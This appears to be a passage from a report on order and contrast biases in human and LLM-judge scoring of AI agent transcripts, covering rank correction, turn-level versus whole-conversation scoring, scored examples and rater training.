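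The correction goes through the scores in the order the rater gave them. For each new item, it finds the rank r whose predicted score is closest to the item's actual score, then inserts the item at that rank in a sorted list. The example below uses five transcripts and assumes no random error (rank 5 is the best).

| Place in the session | True rank | Score | Rank from raw scores | Rank after correction |
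| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The last transcript is better than the first but gets a lower score because it follows three good ones. The correction ranks it correctly, since a score near 2/6 on the fifth item means it is second from the bottom of the five.

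Without random error, the method always recovers the true order. If the errors are never larger than δ and the items are presented in random order, the average mistake in rank, as a fraction of the number of items, is at most a constant times δ. Wang and Pananjady also prove that, in a sufficiently long session, no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Ranking by raw scores has no such guarantee for early items. In a long session with little random error, it puts the first item about a quarter of the list away from its true place on average.

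All of these guarantees depend on the model being right, and it did not quite fit the 240 workers. Their raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the method overcorrected them. Workers had some idea of the range before they started, perhaps from the instructions or the size of their screens, so even their first scores contained information. The basic method ignores the first score, because the first item can only have rank 1 out of 1. A second version allows for prior knowledge by assuming that the rater has already seen a certain number of items, and a larger number makes the correction weaker.

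The method did better than the raw scores in two further experiments with deliberately misleading orders. In one, 50 workers scored five large circles on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.99 when the circles followed five small ones and 6.78 when they followed the same five large ones. The basic method still made large errors, but the version that assumed five or ten earlier items did better than the raw scores. In the other experiment, 50 workers saw the circles in the order of the table above, and only 10 scored the last circle above the first. When the two smallest circles swapped places, 49 of another 50 workers scored them in the right order.

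The correction requires no extra reading, but someone has to choose the number of imaginary earlier items, and the wrong choice can do harm. It suits a team that has only one set of scores and knows the order was lopsided. It is less suitable when the scoring guide defines each score in absolute terms, such as "2 if the agent broke a rule". Wang and Pananjady suggest using the corrected ranking to pick cases for a second look, not to replace the raw scores.

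### Scoring a transcript in parts

A team can control how much each turn counts by scoring the turns separately and combining the scores by a fixed rule. A plain average gives every turn the same weight, but it is a poor rule for finding serious misconduct. In a 200-turn run, a single turn scored 1 among turns scored 5 lowers the average by only 0.02. Taking the lowest score also ignores the order of the turns, and high scores elsewhere don't offset a low one. Both rules assume that the judge scores a given flaw the same way in every turn, but scoring one turn may change how a human rater scores the next.

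Some flaws can't be seen in any single turn. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee company in Singapore, in conversations of five to nine user turns. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions having just remembered a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reply of "Your order is confirmed" looks fine to a judge that reads only that turn.

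People who reviewed the transcripts found 30 recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's LLM judge caught some problems that were visible in a single turn, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, but few or none of those that required comparing turns. They say this is partly because the judge scores turns instead of whole conversations.

The study's own data suggest a different main cause. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, so it had detected many problems that spanned several turns. The scoring guide covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores, and it passed all 220 conversations. The study shows that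 a scoring guide needs a category for such problems, but it can't show how many problems turn-by-turn scoring misses, because it didn't compare the same judge with and without the whole conversation.

Giving the judge all the earlier turns each time preserves the connections between turns, but the judge must read much more text. For a run of 200 steps with 500 tokens each, it would read about 10 million tokens, compared with 100,000 for a single reading.

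*SKG-Eval* (2026) builds a record of what the speakers have claimed and checks each new turn against it. Its scores were much lower than an LLM judge's (0.741 versus 0.994 for Llama 3 70B), especially in long conversations with contradictions several turns apart. This is consistent with LLM judges penalizing distant contradictions too lightly, but the comparison can't show which method's scores are more accurate.

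### Scored examples

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether a scored example in the prompt helps a judge, using 1,753 questions with four answers each. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and succeeded if the best answer alone had the highest score. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of questions without an example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from a different subject worked as well as a good one from the same subject.

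These gains were small and disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores from the judge for each answer (81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one). A one-sentence criterion suited to the subject still added about 2 points after averaging and cost almost nothing.

The experiment provides little evidence about order effects because the judge saw each answer in a separate context. All four answers to a question were also shown with the same example, so a shift that affected all four equally would not have changed the winner. The experiment is still useful evidence against relying on scored examples as a general remedy. With long agent runs, one full example could also double the text the judge has to read.

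### Instructions and training

Asking a model to be fair does not reliably reduce bias. An instruction to avoid position bias sometimes made the bias worse, and neither warnings nor step-by-step reasoning consistently prevented anchoring.

Reasoning may help more with candidate order. When Soumik combined the swap with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%. Soumik attributes this to the fuller prompt making the verdicts in the two orders agree more often. On LLMBar, however, adding the fuller prompt to the swap lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 60.0% to 53.5%, so a team should test the prompt on its own judge first. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not steadily reduce their bias towards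 particular positions in the list of scores.

Warnings have worked poorly on people too. The scholarship program tried to inform its interviewers about contrast, but this made no difference. *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior* (Latham, Wexley and Pursell, 1975) describes an earlier laboratory study in which contrast persisted despite a warning and a fixed standard for comparison. In that study, only an intensive workshop changed people's ratings.

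They then tested such a workshop with 60 managers at a large company, some of whom attended it while others joined a group discussion or received no training. In the workshop, managers watched recorded interviews, rated the applicants and discussed their ratings. To demonstrate contrast, the trainers had them rate two excellent applicants and then an average one. Managers in the discussion groups learned about the same errors and came up with solutions, but did not practice on recordings.

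Six months later, all the managers rated new recordings on a nine-point scale. One test put the same average applicant after either a strong or a weak one. Another kept an applicant's answers the same but reversed their order, so that the poor answers came either first or last. This second test is unusually similar to moving the flawed turns of a transcript.

| Training | Average applicant after a strong one | Average applicant after a weak one | Poor answers first | Poor answers last |
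| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Group discussion | 3.9 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Workshop | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The preceding applicant changed the rating by 3.5 points without training and by 0.1 points after the workshop. Each figure comes from only ten managers, so a contrast effect of up to about 2 points may have remained after the workshop, but the improvement over no training is too large to attribute to chance.

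The results for answer order are less encouraging. Untrained managers showed no clear order effect for the workshop to remove. Managers from the discussion groups rated the applicant 2.3 points lower when the poor answers came last, which is a recency effect. They had discussed the danger of first impressions and may have overcorrected.

This is the best evidence here that training can protect human raters from contrast, and the protection lasted six months. But the training took much more than a paragraph of instructions, and the trainers themselves needed three days of preparation. A team could build a similar workshop from past transcripts, with a mediocre run placed after two excellent ones. Wang and Pananjady mention a lighter method for large grading operations, in which graders occasionally receive essays with known scores and are told when their grading drifts. They consider it effective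 for full-time graders who see many essays, but a rater of long agent runs may finish only a few in a day, and each transcript with a known score would take up a large part of the day.
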